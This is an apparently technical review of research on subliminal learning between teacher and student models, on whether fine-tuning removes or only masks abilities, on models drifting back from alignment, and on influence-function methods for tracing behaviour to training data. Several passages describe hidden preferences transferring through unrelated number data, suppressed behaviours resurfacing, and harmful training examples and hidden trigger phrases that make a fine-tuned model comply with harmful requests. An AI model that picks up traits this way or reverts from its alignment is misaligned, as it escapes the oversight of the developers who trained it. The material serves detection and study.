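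Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' theory that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction. The linear approximation shows why. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by δ, its output on an input with gradient g differs from the base model's by about g · δ. A student that starts at the base and learns to match this output by squared loss changes its weights by η(g · δ)g. The overlap of this change with δ is η(g · δ)², which is never negative, so no input, whatever its subject, moves the student away from the teacher. The guarantee no longer holds if the student has a different base, because its gradients are different. Even with a shared base, the guarantee covers only the overall direction of the change,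 not any one trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that a shared starting point is required. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models with 160 million weights, whose developers had varied the random initial weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. For each pairing, they counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student, and measured how far their probability exceeded that of a matched control.

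| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even in the last row there were far more such students than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require a shared base, though a shared base makes it much larger. In a second model family, OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 for models that shared only their initial weights and 3.4 for models that shared only their pretraining corpus. The pretraining corpus may therefore matter as much as the initial weights.

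Other tests between model families found little or no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from 0 in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. An experiment with less data could easily miss an effect as weak as the one in Llama.

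Abilities can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. Training on those answers made a student with the same base 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The fine-tuning settings matter as well as the base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. At LoRA rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model, so a developer who tested only that way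 would have concluded that the numbers did almost nothing. The effect was weaker at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. However, Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning in Pythia, so the title's claim is too broad.

### How much of the base model survives

Fine-tuning can make an ability disappear from a model's replies without removing it from the weights. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, most often the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning datasets, b always appeared exactly one more time than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

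The models fine-tuned on such data lost their accuracy at counting a's, but the ability was still there. Jain and colleagues restored their accuracy by deleting just 5 to 15 neurons, which also made the models worse at the new task. A simple classifier could predict the number of a's from the models' internal activity. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the old ability mostly intact and added a thin "wrapper" around it, in this case something like "add one".

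They found similar results in models that write children's stories. After pretraining on stories that included plot twists, they fine-tuned the models to avoid twists, then trained them to write twists again. The fine-tuning reduced twists to 12% of stories in two of the models, the same rate as in a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps of renewed training, those two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. They regained the behaviour faster than the control learned it, but not enormously faster.

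The wrapper finding fits the evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features, but Jain and colleagues' own results show that it doesn't always hold. They had built a shortcut into the letter data, so a thin wrapper was enough. When they removed the shortcut and raised the learning rate, fine-tuning changed the underlying computation. In a model they had built by hand to count the letter a, attention moved away from that letter.

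Two later results from Hahm and colleagues challenge the broad view that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper that hides or redirects old abilities. First, training on their documents barely changed the model's replies but changed the effect of the next round of fine-tuning. The wrapper view doesn't describe this well, because the link between the two behaviours was new. Second, when they trained the document-trained models to stop giving the unwanted replies before fine-tuning them on the harmless behaviour, the unwanted behaviour stayed at 0%. This shows that suppression can survive one kind of later fine-tuning, but not that the behaviour was gone, since they did not try to train it back directly, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists.

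### Whether pretraining pulls a model back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a stronger claim: that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger. They call this elasticity and compare it to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the soft one stretches more under the same force. Their theorem rests on these premises:

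1. All text consists of 0s and 1s, and a dataset is a branching tree of possible continuations, each with a probability.
2. A model learns this tree perfectly down to some depth, which increases with the model's size, and uses it to compress the text. Better compression is equivalent to lower loss.
3. The model trains on three datasets combined: a large one (pretraining), a small one (alignment, which teaches the model to be helpful and harmless) and a tiny one (the later disturbance). The probability of each continuation is its average over the three, weighted by their sizes.
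4. In every dataset, the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few continuations are far more common than the rest, with identical parameters.
5. The large dataset is vastly larger than the small one, and the small one vastly larger than the tiny one.

Under these premises, as the tiny dataset grows, compression of the small dataset changes faster than compression of the large one, roughly by the ratio of their sizes. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, compression of the alignment data would change about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

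Ji and colleagues name the fourth premise as the main weakness of their theory, but the third causes more trouble. The one-weight model does reproduce the ratio when all the data train together. Add one more example that pulls to 2, and the joint result rises by about 0.000002. The average loss then falls by about 0.000002 on the 100 fine-tuning examples and rises by about 0.0000000002 on the million pretraining examples, a ten-thousandth as much. This happens because the pulls of all the examples cancel at the joint minimum, so a small move changes the two total losses by equal and opposite amounts. The same cancellation holds in Ji and colleagues' own set-up. It contradicts a further part of the theorem, which has compression of both datasets changing in the same direction. (Their proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps.)

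Developers, however, train the fine-tuned model on the new examples alone rather than retraining on the combined data. Starting from 0.658, ten more steps on examples that pull the weight toward 0 bring it down to 0.23, while ten steps on examples that pull it toward 2 bring it up to 1.53. The million pretraining examples play no part in either result, so the weight returns toward 0 only if the new data pull it there. The theorem therefore can't explain why a real model would return to its pretrained behaviour.

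Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training loss was lower in the second case in all 27 comparisons, which they interpreted as resistance to moving away from pretraining. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, and the earlier checkpoints' outputs may simply have been easier to predict.

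Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models trained on more positive or safe examples started better, fell faster and ended worse. The faster fall fits the one-weight model, in which a weight further from its new target moves faster. But in that model, the further weight never overtakes one that started closer, so the reversal in the final order needs another explanation. A thin wrapper might explain the speed of the fall, but it doesn't obviously explain the reversal.

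Ji and colleagues also found that the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, using Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and TinyLlama checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. This may be because more capable models learn any new dataset faster, including the negative one. To separate this from a pull towards the pretrained behaviour, one could fine-tune the same models towards a third behaviour, equally far from the aligned and the pretrained ones, and see whether they learn it just as quickly.

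## Influence functions computed from a single checkpoint

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a training example would change the model. The calculation uses a single checkpoint, usually the finished model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s for much simpler models, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### The classical formula

Suppose fine-tuning has reached the minimum of J, the average loss over N examples, so the gradient of J is zero. We now lower the weight of one example z by a small amount ε. Training then minimises J − εL(z), where L(z) is the loss on z, and the minimum moves by some small change Δθ. We can find this change in four steps:

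1. At the new minimum the gradient of J − εL(z) is zero, so the gradient of J equals ε∇L(z), where ∇ stands for "gradient of".
2. Near the old minimum, the gradient of J grows in proportion to the distance moved. It is about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian of J.
3. Setting the two equal gives Δθ ≈ εH⁻¹∇L(z). The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ undoes multiplication by H. With a single weight, it simply divides by the curvature.
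4. Removing the example altogether means ε = 1/N. Multiplying the weight change by the gradient of the behaviour measure f gives the predicted effect:

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

An example therefore scores highly if its gradient overlaps with that of the behaviour measure, especially in directions where the training loss is flat.

In the one-weight model, 99 examples pull the weight toward 1 and one pulls it toward 2. The weight settles at 1.01 when training converges. At that weight, the slope of the loss on the one differing example is 1.01 − 2 = −0.99 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing that example changes the weight by −0.0099. The true change is −0.01.

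The formula is less accurate when training stops after ten steps, with the weight at 0.658. We remove the example by setting its multiplier to 0, while each of the other 99 losses is still multiplied by 1/100. (The figure of 0.651 given earlier came from averaging over the remaining 99.) Ten steps from the base model now bring the weight to 0.647, a change of −0.0104. The slope on the removed example at 0.658 is −1.34, so the formula predicts a change of −0.0134, which is 29% too large. The formula overestimates the change because it assumes that the weight settles completely after the removal, although ten steps cover only about 65% of the distance. Using the example's slope at the end of training partly offsets this error, because that slope is smaller in magnitude than the −2 at the start.

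Summing the scores gives a wrong estimate of the whole dataset's effect, even without redundancy among the examples. At a converged minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel, so their scores sum to zero however much the dataset changed the model. In the one-weight model trained to convergence, the formula predicts that removing all 100 examples would leave the weight unchanged, but the weight would return from 1.01 to 0. After ten training steps, the formula predicts a change of −0.35, and the true change is −0.66.

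### How fine-tuning breaks the premises

The derivation assumes that training has converged, that the minimum is unique, and that the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Fine-tuning a language model usually violates all three assumptions.

Developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient of the training loss is not zero at the final checkpoint. For example, the bad career advice model of Paulo and colleagues was trained on each example only once.

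A model with billions of weights can fit a few thousand examples in many different ways. For example, if a model has two weights a and b and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)², training from a base model at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5), and both endpoints have zero loss. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. The base model determines where fine-tuning ends, but the influence function formula has no term for the starting point. This is probably a smaller problem in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because every rerun starts from the same base weights instead of a new random set.

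The loss of a neural network also curves downwards in some directions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a curvature of about −5 in the most negative direction for an image classifier. The constant that researchers normally add to stabilise the calculation, around 0.0001, is too small to offset this. The paper also proves that the formula can still hold without convexity. If the Hessian is invertible and the gradient is zero, a slightly altered loss has a point of zero gradient nearby, where the formula predicts. However, retraining the model on the altered loss would not necessarily end at that point.

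### Whose curvature to use

A fine-tuned model has been trained on two losses, and the formula doesn't specify which loss's Hessian to use. Fine-tuning follows only the gradients of the new examples, so the curvature should normally come from them too. If we instead sum the curvature over the million pretraining examples and the 100 new ones in the one-weight model, the predicted change shrinks from −0.0134 to −1.34/1,000,100, or about −0.0000013. The true change is roughly 8,000 times larger. The smaller prediction would apply if a developer trained on all the data together.

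The formula should include the pretraining curvature if the developer mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning batches. If the developer penalises distance from the base weights, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did, the penalty also adds curvature in every direction. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) left for later work the separate problem of dividing credit between the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. They studied replies from a fine-tuned assistant but calculated influence using pretrained models.

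Most researchers also replace the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian has two parts, one from the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and one from the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, which amounts to treating the outputs as linear in the weights. With the usual losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, though it can have zero curvature in some directions.

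### What damping does

To make the curvature matrix invertible, researchers use damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss of λ/2 times the squared distance from the current weights. Damping can change which examples look influential.

Suppose a model has one steep direction with curvature 10 and one flat direction with curvature 0.1. The behaviour measure has gradient (1, 1), so it responds equally to both. Example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 0.1). Leaving out the factor 1/N, their scores are:

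| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

Without damping (λ = 0), B is ten times as influential as A, because even a small gradient moves the weights a long way in a direction where the loss is flat. At λ = 1 they are equally influential, and at λ = 10 A is five times as influential as B. As λ grows further, the influence scores become proportional to the dot products of the gradients.

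No general rule gives the right value of λ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats it as a setting to tune. In the one-weight model, λ = 0.29 would turn the prediction of −0.0134 into the correct −0.0104, but we can calculate that λ only because we already know the correct answer. λ can correct the prediction because stopping training early, like λ, limits how far the weights move, most of all in flat directions.

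### The question the formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that on neural networks the formula predicts something other than a rerun. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compute it, they start at the final weights θₛ and minimise the sum of three terms:

- the average Bregman divergence between the model's new outputs on the training examples and its current ones, which for squared loss is half the squared difference
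- minus ε times the loss on the example to be removed
- λ/2 times the squared distance from θₛ.

The PBRF therefore describes a model that gets worse at one example while changing its other outputs and its weights as little as possible. The current weights are the optimum when ε is zero, whether or not training has converged. In the one-weight model without damping, the PBRF is −0.0136, close to the formula's −0.0134, but the true effect is −0.0104.

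Bae and colleagues split the difference between the formula and a rerun into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap arises because a rerun begins at the original starting weights, while the formula considers only the neighbourhood of the final ones.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the weights near θₛ when a rerun would not.
3. The non-convergence gap is the effect of simply training for longer. If we restart the one-weight model from 0.658 without the example and take five more steps, the weight rises to 0.797. Nearly all of that movement comes from the other 99 examples, and it has the opposite sign to the effect of the removal.
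4. The linearisation error comes from extending a slope in a straight line. It accounts for the difference between −0.0136 and −0.0134.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Removing more examples sharply increases the linearisation error.

In their experiments on tables, images and text, the three gaps were larger than the two errors. For a small language model trained from scratch, the non-convergence gap was the largest. They also tested five image networks by removing 20 training examples, one at a time. The formula's predictions had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from the original starting weights. With only 20 removals, each correlation is imprecise, and a single removal may change a network less than retraining noise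 does, but the contrast is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and that this is enough for tasks such as finding wrong labels. It is not enough for a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning without certain examples would have produced. Grosse and colleagues also validated their scores against the PBRF, and acknowledge that they did not check how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. Researchers now sometimes state this narrower meaning explicitly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), on how language models learn grammar, interprets its scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of retraining without it.

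### Computing the inverse

Koh and Liang used LiSSA, an iterative solver that never builds the curvature matrix. It uses the series 1/h = α[1 + (1 − αh) + (1 − αh)² + …], which holds if α is small enough and has an equivalent for matrices. Each further term needs only the product of the curvature matrix and a vector, which takes about as much compute as a gradient or somewhat more. An accurate answer can take thousands of terms.

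Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J terms has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.05 and 100 terms, that adds 0.2. In the two-direction example, this hardly changes A's score but cuts B's by more than half. Someone who sets λ to zero and stops the solver early is therefore still using damping, at a strength they did not choose.

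EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion weights, avoids the long series by assuming a simple structure for the curvature:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately, as if weights in different layers did not interact.
2. For each layer, record two small matrices: A, the average products of its inputs, and S, the average products of the gradients at its outputs. Use answers sampled from the model itself instead of the training answers. Assume that inputs and output gradients are independent, so that A and S together determine the layer's curvature.
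3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, and combine them into a set of directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the curvature afresh in each of these directions. This is the eigenvalue correction. The older K-FAC method multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S instead.
5. Express the gradient of the behaviour measure in these directions, divide each part by its curvature plus λ, and convert back.
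6. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would contain about 280 trillion numbers. A and S contain about 17 million each. Grosse and colleagues report accuracy similar to LiSSA's with far less computation, although they covered only some of each model's layers, excluding attention.

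Steps 1 to 4 are done once per model, and step 5 once per question. Step 6 needs a gradient for every candidate example, which is a serious obstacle for a pretraining corpus but takes only one pass through a small fine-tuning dataset. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to store the training gradients so that later questions need no new pass.

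Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and scores each example by ∇f · ∇L(z), or by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The dot product is, up to a constant factor, the limit of an influence function as the damping grows.

DataInf is a faster approximation for models fine-tuned with LoRA, where the gradients cover only the small added matrices. It estimates each layer's curvature from the outer product of each example's gradient with itself. The influence formula requires averaging these products over all examples, adding damping and inverting the result. DataInf instead adds damping to each example's product, inverts it, and then averages the inverses. Each inverse has a simple closed form, so DataInf doesn't need to invert a large matrix numerically.

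DataInf averages the inverses of the damped per-example curvatures instead of inverting the damped average, which introduces error. With one weight, two gradients of 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the damped average curvature is (1 + 9)/2 + 1 = 6, and its inverse is 0.17. Averaging the separate inverses, 1/2 and 1/10, gives 0.30. With many examples whose gradients point in different directions, each direction is steep for only one example and flat for all the others, so the average inverse stays close to 1/λ and DataInf comes very close to plain gradient similarity.

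*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses LoGra as a comparison. LoGra compresses each gradient to at most 18,432 numbers, corrects it with a K-FAC estimate of the curvature, and then scales it to length 1. Scaling stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating every list of influential examples, but it also discards information about how large an example's effect is.

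In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained small GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and used them to compare gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar. They retrained the models on controlled splits of the data to check whether the examples each method ranked highest affected the behaviour. On average they did, but these examples didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A method therefore hasn't necessarily failed if its top-ranked examples have no obvious connection to the behaviour.

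### Further training as the standard

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may have the dataset but not the training settings or the base model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that such a person can measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, but not what the example contributed during the original training. They measure sensitivity by training the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and taking the difference. This subtraction removes most of the effect of the extra training, and averaging over many data orders reduces the noise.

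In the one-weight model, the difference depends on how long the further training lasts. It is −0.0013 after one further step and −0.0078 after ten, and it approaches −0.01 as training continues.

Wei and colleagues show that the common methods all approximate this procedure. Gradient similarity treats the loss as linear around the final weights, and influence functions treat it as quadratic. They also derive a correction for models that have not converged, which existing methods omit. The correction evaluates the example's gradient at the weights where training on all the data would have ended. In the one-weight model, it changes the prediction from −0.0134 to −0.0099, which is correct for a run that continues to the end.

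One study tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, an image classifier, and BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In each case, it measured the model's true sensitivity to 50 or 100 training examples by training the model further with 100 different data orders. The BERT measurements alone took about 1,000 GPU hours. The study then compared each method's scores with the measured sensitivities using cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale.

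Gradient similarity matched further training best at the start, and its accuracy usually fell as training continued. DataInf behaved almost identically, and the cosine similarity between the two methods' scores was typically above 0.95. Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but they never matched further training as well as gradient similarity did at its best. EK-FAC was worse than LiSSA on three of the tabular datasets and as good or better on the other three tasks. LiSSA did consistently worse with the exact Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

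The example with a steep and a flat direction shows why the early and late results differ. With a learning rate of 0.05, removing A changes the behaviour measure by 0.05 after one step of further training, and removing B changes it by 0.005 (again leaving out 1/N), which is the 10-to-1 ratio that gradient similarity predicts. After 100 steps, the effect of A has levelled off at 0.10, but the effect of B has reached 0.39 and is still growing towards the 1.0 that the influence function predicts. The loss of a real network is not a simple quadratic, which may be why influence functions are only moderately accurate even late in training.

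All the methods did much worse on image and text data than on tabular data. For BERT, nearly all of the 50 examples had a measured sensitivity close to zero, with one or two exceptions at either end. Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not resemble further training at all on the image and text tasks. They also compared the scores with retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets and found almost no correlation.

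Further training is the wrong standard for someone who fine-tuned the model and still has the base weights, because they can rerun the fine-tuning on altered data and measure contribution directly. The two methods can give different results. If the model learned something from one example early in training and later examples only preserved it, the model would lose it in a rerun without the first example, but not in further training without that example.

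Schioppa and colleagues found a similar decline in a stricter test on a single run. They took a checkpoint of BERT fine-tuned on the same film reviews and chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They then continued training from that checkpoint once for each training example, giving that example slightly less weight, and measured the change in loss on the test examples. They kept the batches and all other random choices fixed, and repeated the experiment 25 times with different examples. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was high for the first few steps, then dropped quickly and stayed near zero. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the correlation started lower and also declined.

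Their explanation is that two almost identical training runs diverge. They prove an upper bound on the distance between the two sets of weights that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and the distance did grow exponentially in their experiments. Once the runs have diverged, a linear prediction made at the starting checkpoint is no longer useful, however accurately one computes the inverse Hessian.

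Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse for influence functions on tabular data. A likely reason is that they averaged over runs with different data orders. Drift may raise a test loss in one run and lower it in another, leaving a small average effect that the formula can still predict. Their similarity scores rose with the number of data orders averaged, and most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20. Accurate predictions are also possible for a single run despite the drift, as Ilyas and Engstrom showed for small removals by differentiating through every step of training.

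Schioppa and colleagues suggest using influence functions to correct individual wrong predictions, which requires the estimates to be accurate for only a short stretch of training. They found the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the right answer for the test case, and trained for at most 50 more steps. On film reviews, this worked far more often than doing the same with random examples of the same class. For the image classifier, the success rate was only 2% higher.

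### Representation similarity and learned scores

By 2024 many researchers doubted that influence functions worked on large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested LiSSA, DataInf and gradient similarity against representation similarity, a simpler method that compares the model's internal activity on two texts and uses no gradients.

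One study used LoRA to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on mixtures of 20 harmful answers and varying numbers of harmless ones. For each harmful test prompt, it checked whether the training example each method scored highest was harmful. When half of the data was harmful, every method succeeded at least 82% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, the success rates for Llama 2 were 0.1% for gradient similarity, 0.3% for LiSSA, 7.3% for DataInf and 97.7% for representation similarity. Representation similarity was also better at matching test sentences to training examples with the same emotion, grammatical task or hidden trigger phrase.

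These tests measure whether a method finds examples of the same kind, not whether those examples changed the model. Two texts can be similar even if the model learned nothing from either. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since the Llama 2 model complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with fewer than 1% after training on harmless data alone. But Li and colleagues didn't rerun the training to find out which individual examples were responsible.

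Their version of LiSSA may also have been a poor test of influence functions. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of gradient similarity's in 16 of 18 comparisons, which would happen if the solver stopped close to its starting point, the plain gradient, or if damping outweighed the curvature. They list errors in the inverse among the causes of failure, along with uncertain convergence and a weak link between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

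Wang and colleagues show how much a more accurate inverse can help. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it in rounds. Each round multiplies the current answer by the damped curvature of a random batch, measures how far the result is from the gradient of the behaviour measure, and uses EK-FAC to turn that error into a correction. Suppose that in some direction the gradient is 1, the true curvature is 10, and EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 8. The first answer is 1/8 = 0.125. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.25, which is 0.25 too high, so ASTRA subtracts 0.25/8 from the answer to get 0.094. The next round gives 0.102, close to the correct 0.1. On real networks, ASTRA usually needed fewer than 200 rounds.

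ASTRA's predictions were compared with the results of retraining on random halves of the training data, using small networks for tables and images and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The GPT-2 test took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when scores were averaged across models trained with different seeds. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was for an image network whose layers fit EK-FAC's assumptions badly, where averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC.

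The improvement came largely from flat directions. On two image datasets, Wang and colleagues computed the scores using only directions above a certain curvature, and the LDS fell as they excluded more of the flat ones. This supports the classical formula and is evidence against both the view that only steep directions matter and methods that compress gradients by keeping only steep directions.

Sun and colleagues' method, AirRep, learns from real fine-tuning runs instead of using gradients. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, and recorded the loss on held-out examples. They then trained a text encoder with 30 million parameters to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a given example. When AirRep scores a subset, it gives more weight to the examples most relevant to the test case instead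 of adding up all the scores equally.

They tested it on four instruction datasets that the encoder had not seen during training, again by reruns on random subsets. The scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B were:

| Method | Average LDS | LDS on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| LoGra (influence function) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gradient similarity (TracIn) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary text similarity | 0.08 | 0.27 |
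| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Similarity of internal activity, the kind of method that did best in Li and colleagues' tests, does worst here. The two studies used different models, training settings and tests, and Sun and colleagues' other results suggest that the choice of test matters a great deal. When they checked only whether the top-ranked example had the same safe or unsafe label as the test case, ordinary text similarity was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for AirRep and 83.2% for LoGra. On the same dataset, AirRep predicted the results of reruns much better than the other two methods.

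These scores are not comparable with ASTRA's 0.5, because the datasets, models and amount of seed noise differ. An average correlation of 0.26 is still weak, possibly in part because of noise in the reruns.

AirRep also takes a lot of computation to set up. Training a reduced version from scratch, one that roughly matches a compact LoGra, saves computation overall only after scoring about 475,000 examples, far more than a small fine-tuning dataset contains. A ready-made encoder avoids this training, and the one trained on results from the half-billion-weight model also worked for Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights. However, Sun and colleagues trained it only to rank subsets correctly, so its scores don't estimate how much the loss would change.

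## Influence traced through the whole fine-tuning run

Unrolled differentiation treats fine-tuning as one long calculation that begins with the base weights, passes through every update and ends with the behaviour measure. Differentiating through this calculation shows how the measure would respond to a small change in the multiplier on each example's loss. An influence function instead starts from the finished model and leaves out the steps that produced it.

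This approach suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. The calculation requires a starting point that doesn't depend on the data under study, and the base weights stay the same however a developer changes the fine-tuning dataset. It doesn't require the pretraining data, because the effects of that data are already in the base weights. The developer also controls the run, and can fix the seed, record the order of the examples and save checkpoints. The run is short too, at about 370 steps for the bad career advice model, whereas pretraining even a small model can take tens of thousands.

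### Differentiating every update

Let m be the multiplier on the loss of one example z, which is 1 in normal training and 0 when we remove z. Let D be the rate at which the weights change as m rises. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive D from the update rule of gradient descent, one step at a time:

1. At the base model D is zero, because the base weights don't depend on m.
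2. Each step carries the existing change forward. If the weights have shifted by a small amount, the slopes of the loss have shifted by H times that amount, where H is the Hessian for the current batch. A step with learning rate η therefore turns D into D − ηHD.
3. If z is in the current batch of B examples, the step also adds a new change of −(η/B)∇L(z), with the gradient taken at the current weights.
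4. After the last step, the predicted effect of removing z is −∇f · D.

Steps 2 and 3 together give

new D = D − ηHD − (η/B)∇L(z)

where the last term drops out whenever z is not in the batch. This formula never inverts the Hessian, and it doesn't require training to have converged. The only approximation left is the straight line from m = 1 to m = 0.

In the one-weight model, every batch contains all 100 examples, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. For the example that pulls w towards 2, each step therefore multiplies D by 0.9 and adds 0.001 × (2 − w). D is 0.002 after the first step, 0.0037 after the second and 0.01036 after the tenth, so the predicted effect of removing the example is −0.01036. The true effect is −0.01041, and the influence function predicted −0.0134.

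The first of the ten steps contributes 0.0008 to the final D and the last contributes 0.0014. The example's slope is steeper at the start, but each later step shrinks earlier contributions by a tenth. The influence of an example that appears only once in a run can therefore depend on when it appears, and a formula based on the final checkpoint can't account for that.

Exact derivatives still don't give the effect of the whole dataset. The predicted effects of removing each of the 100 examples add up to −0.39, but removing them all would return the weight to 0, a change of −0.66. The derivatives measure what happens when examples count slightly less in training, and extrapolating linearly from that is a poor way to predict the result of training with no examples.

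### SOURCE

Exact unrolling used to be practical only for tiny networks. The largest that Bae and colleagues knew of in 2024 had 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, approximates the calculation using a handful of checkpoints:

1. Divide the run into a few segments. Most of their tests used three segments and six checkpoints.
2. Within each segment, average the curvature and each example's gradient over the checkpoints, and treat both as constant. EK-FAC supplies the curvature.
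3. Calculate what each example contributes in each segment. In a direction with curvature h, over K steps with learning rate η, the contribution is the example's average gradient times (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h, divided by the number of examples.
4. Multiply this by e^(−ηKh) for every later segment, using that segment's values. This factor is the share of the change that survives further training. It is close to 0 in steep directions and close to 1 in flat ones.
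5. Add up the segments and take the dot product with the gradient of the behaviour measure.

In steep directions, the fraction in step 3 is close to 1/h, as in an influence function without damping. In flat directions it is close to ηK, so the length of the run limits how far an example can move the weights. In the earlier example with a steep and a flat direction, the true effects of A and B after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 were 0.10 and 0.39. SOURCE gives the same values, while an undamped influence function gives 0.10 and 1.00.

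The fraction also behaves much like 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which is the damped influence function. This gives a reason for damping and a starting value for λ. In the same example, λ would be 0.2 and the damped scores would be 0.098 and 0.33.

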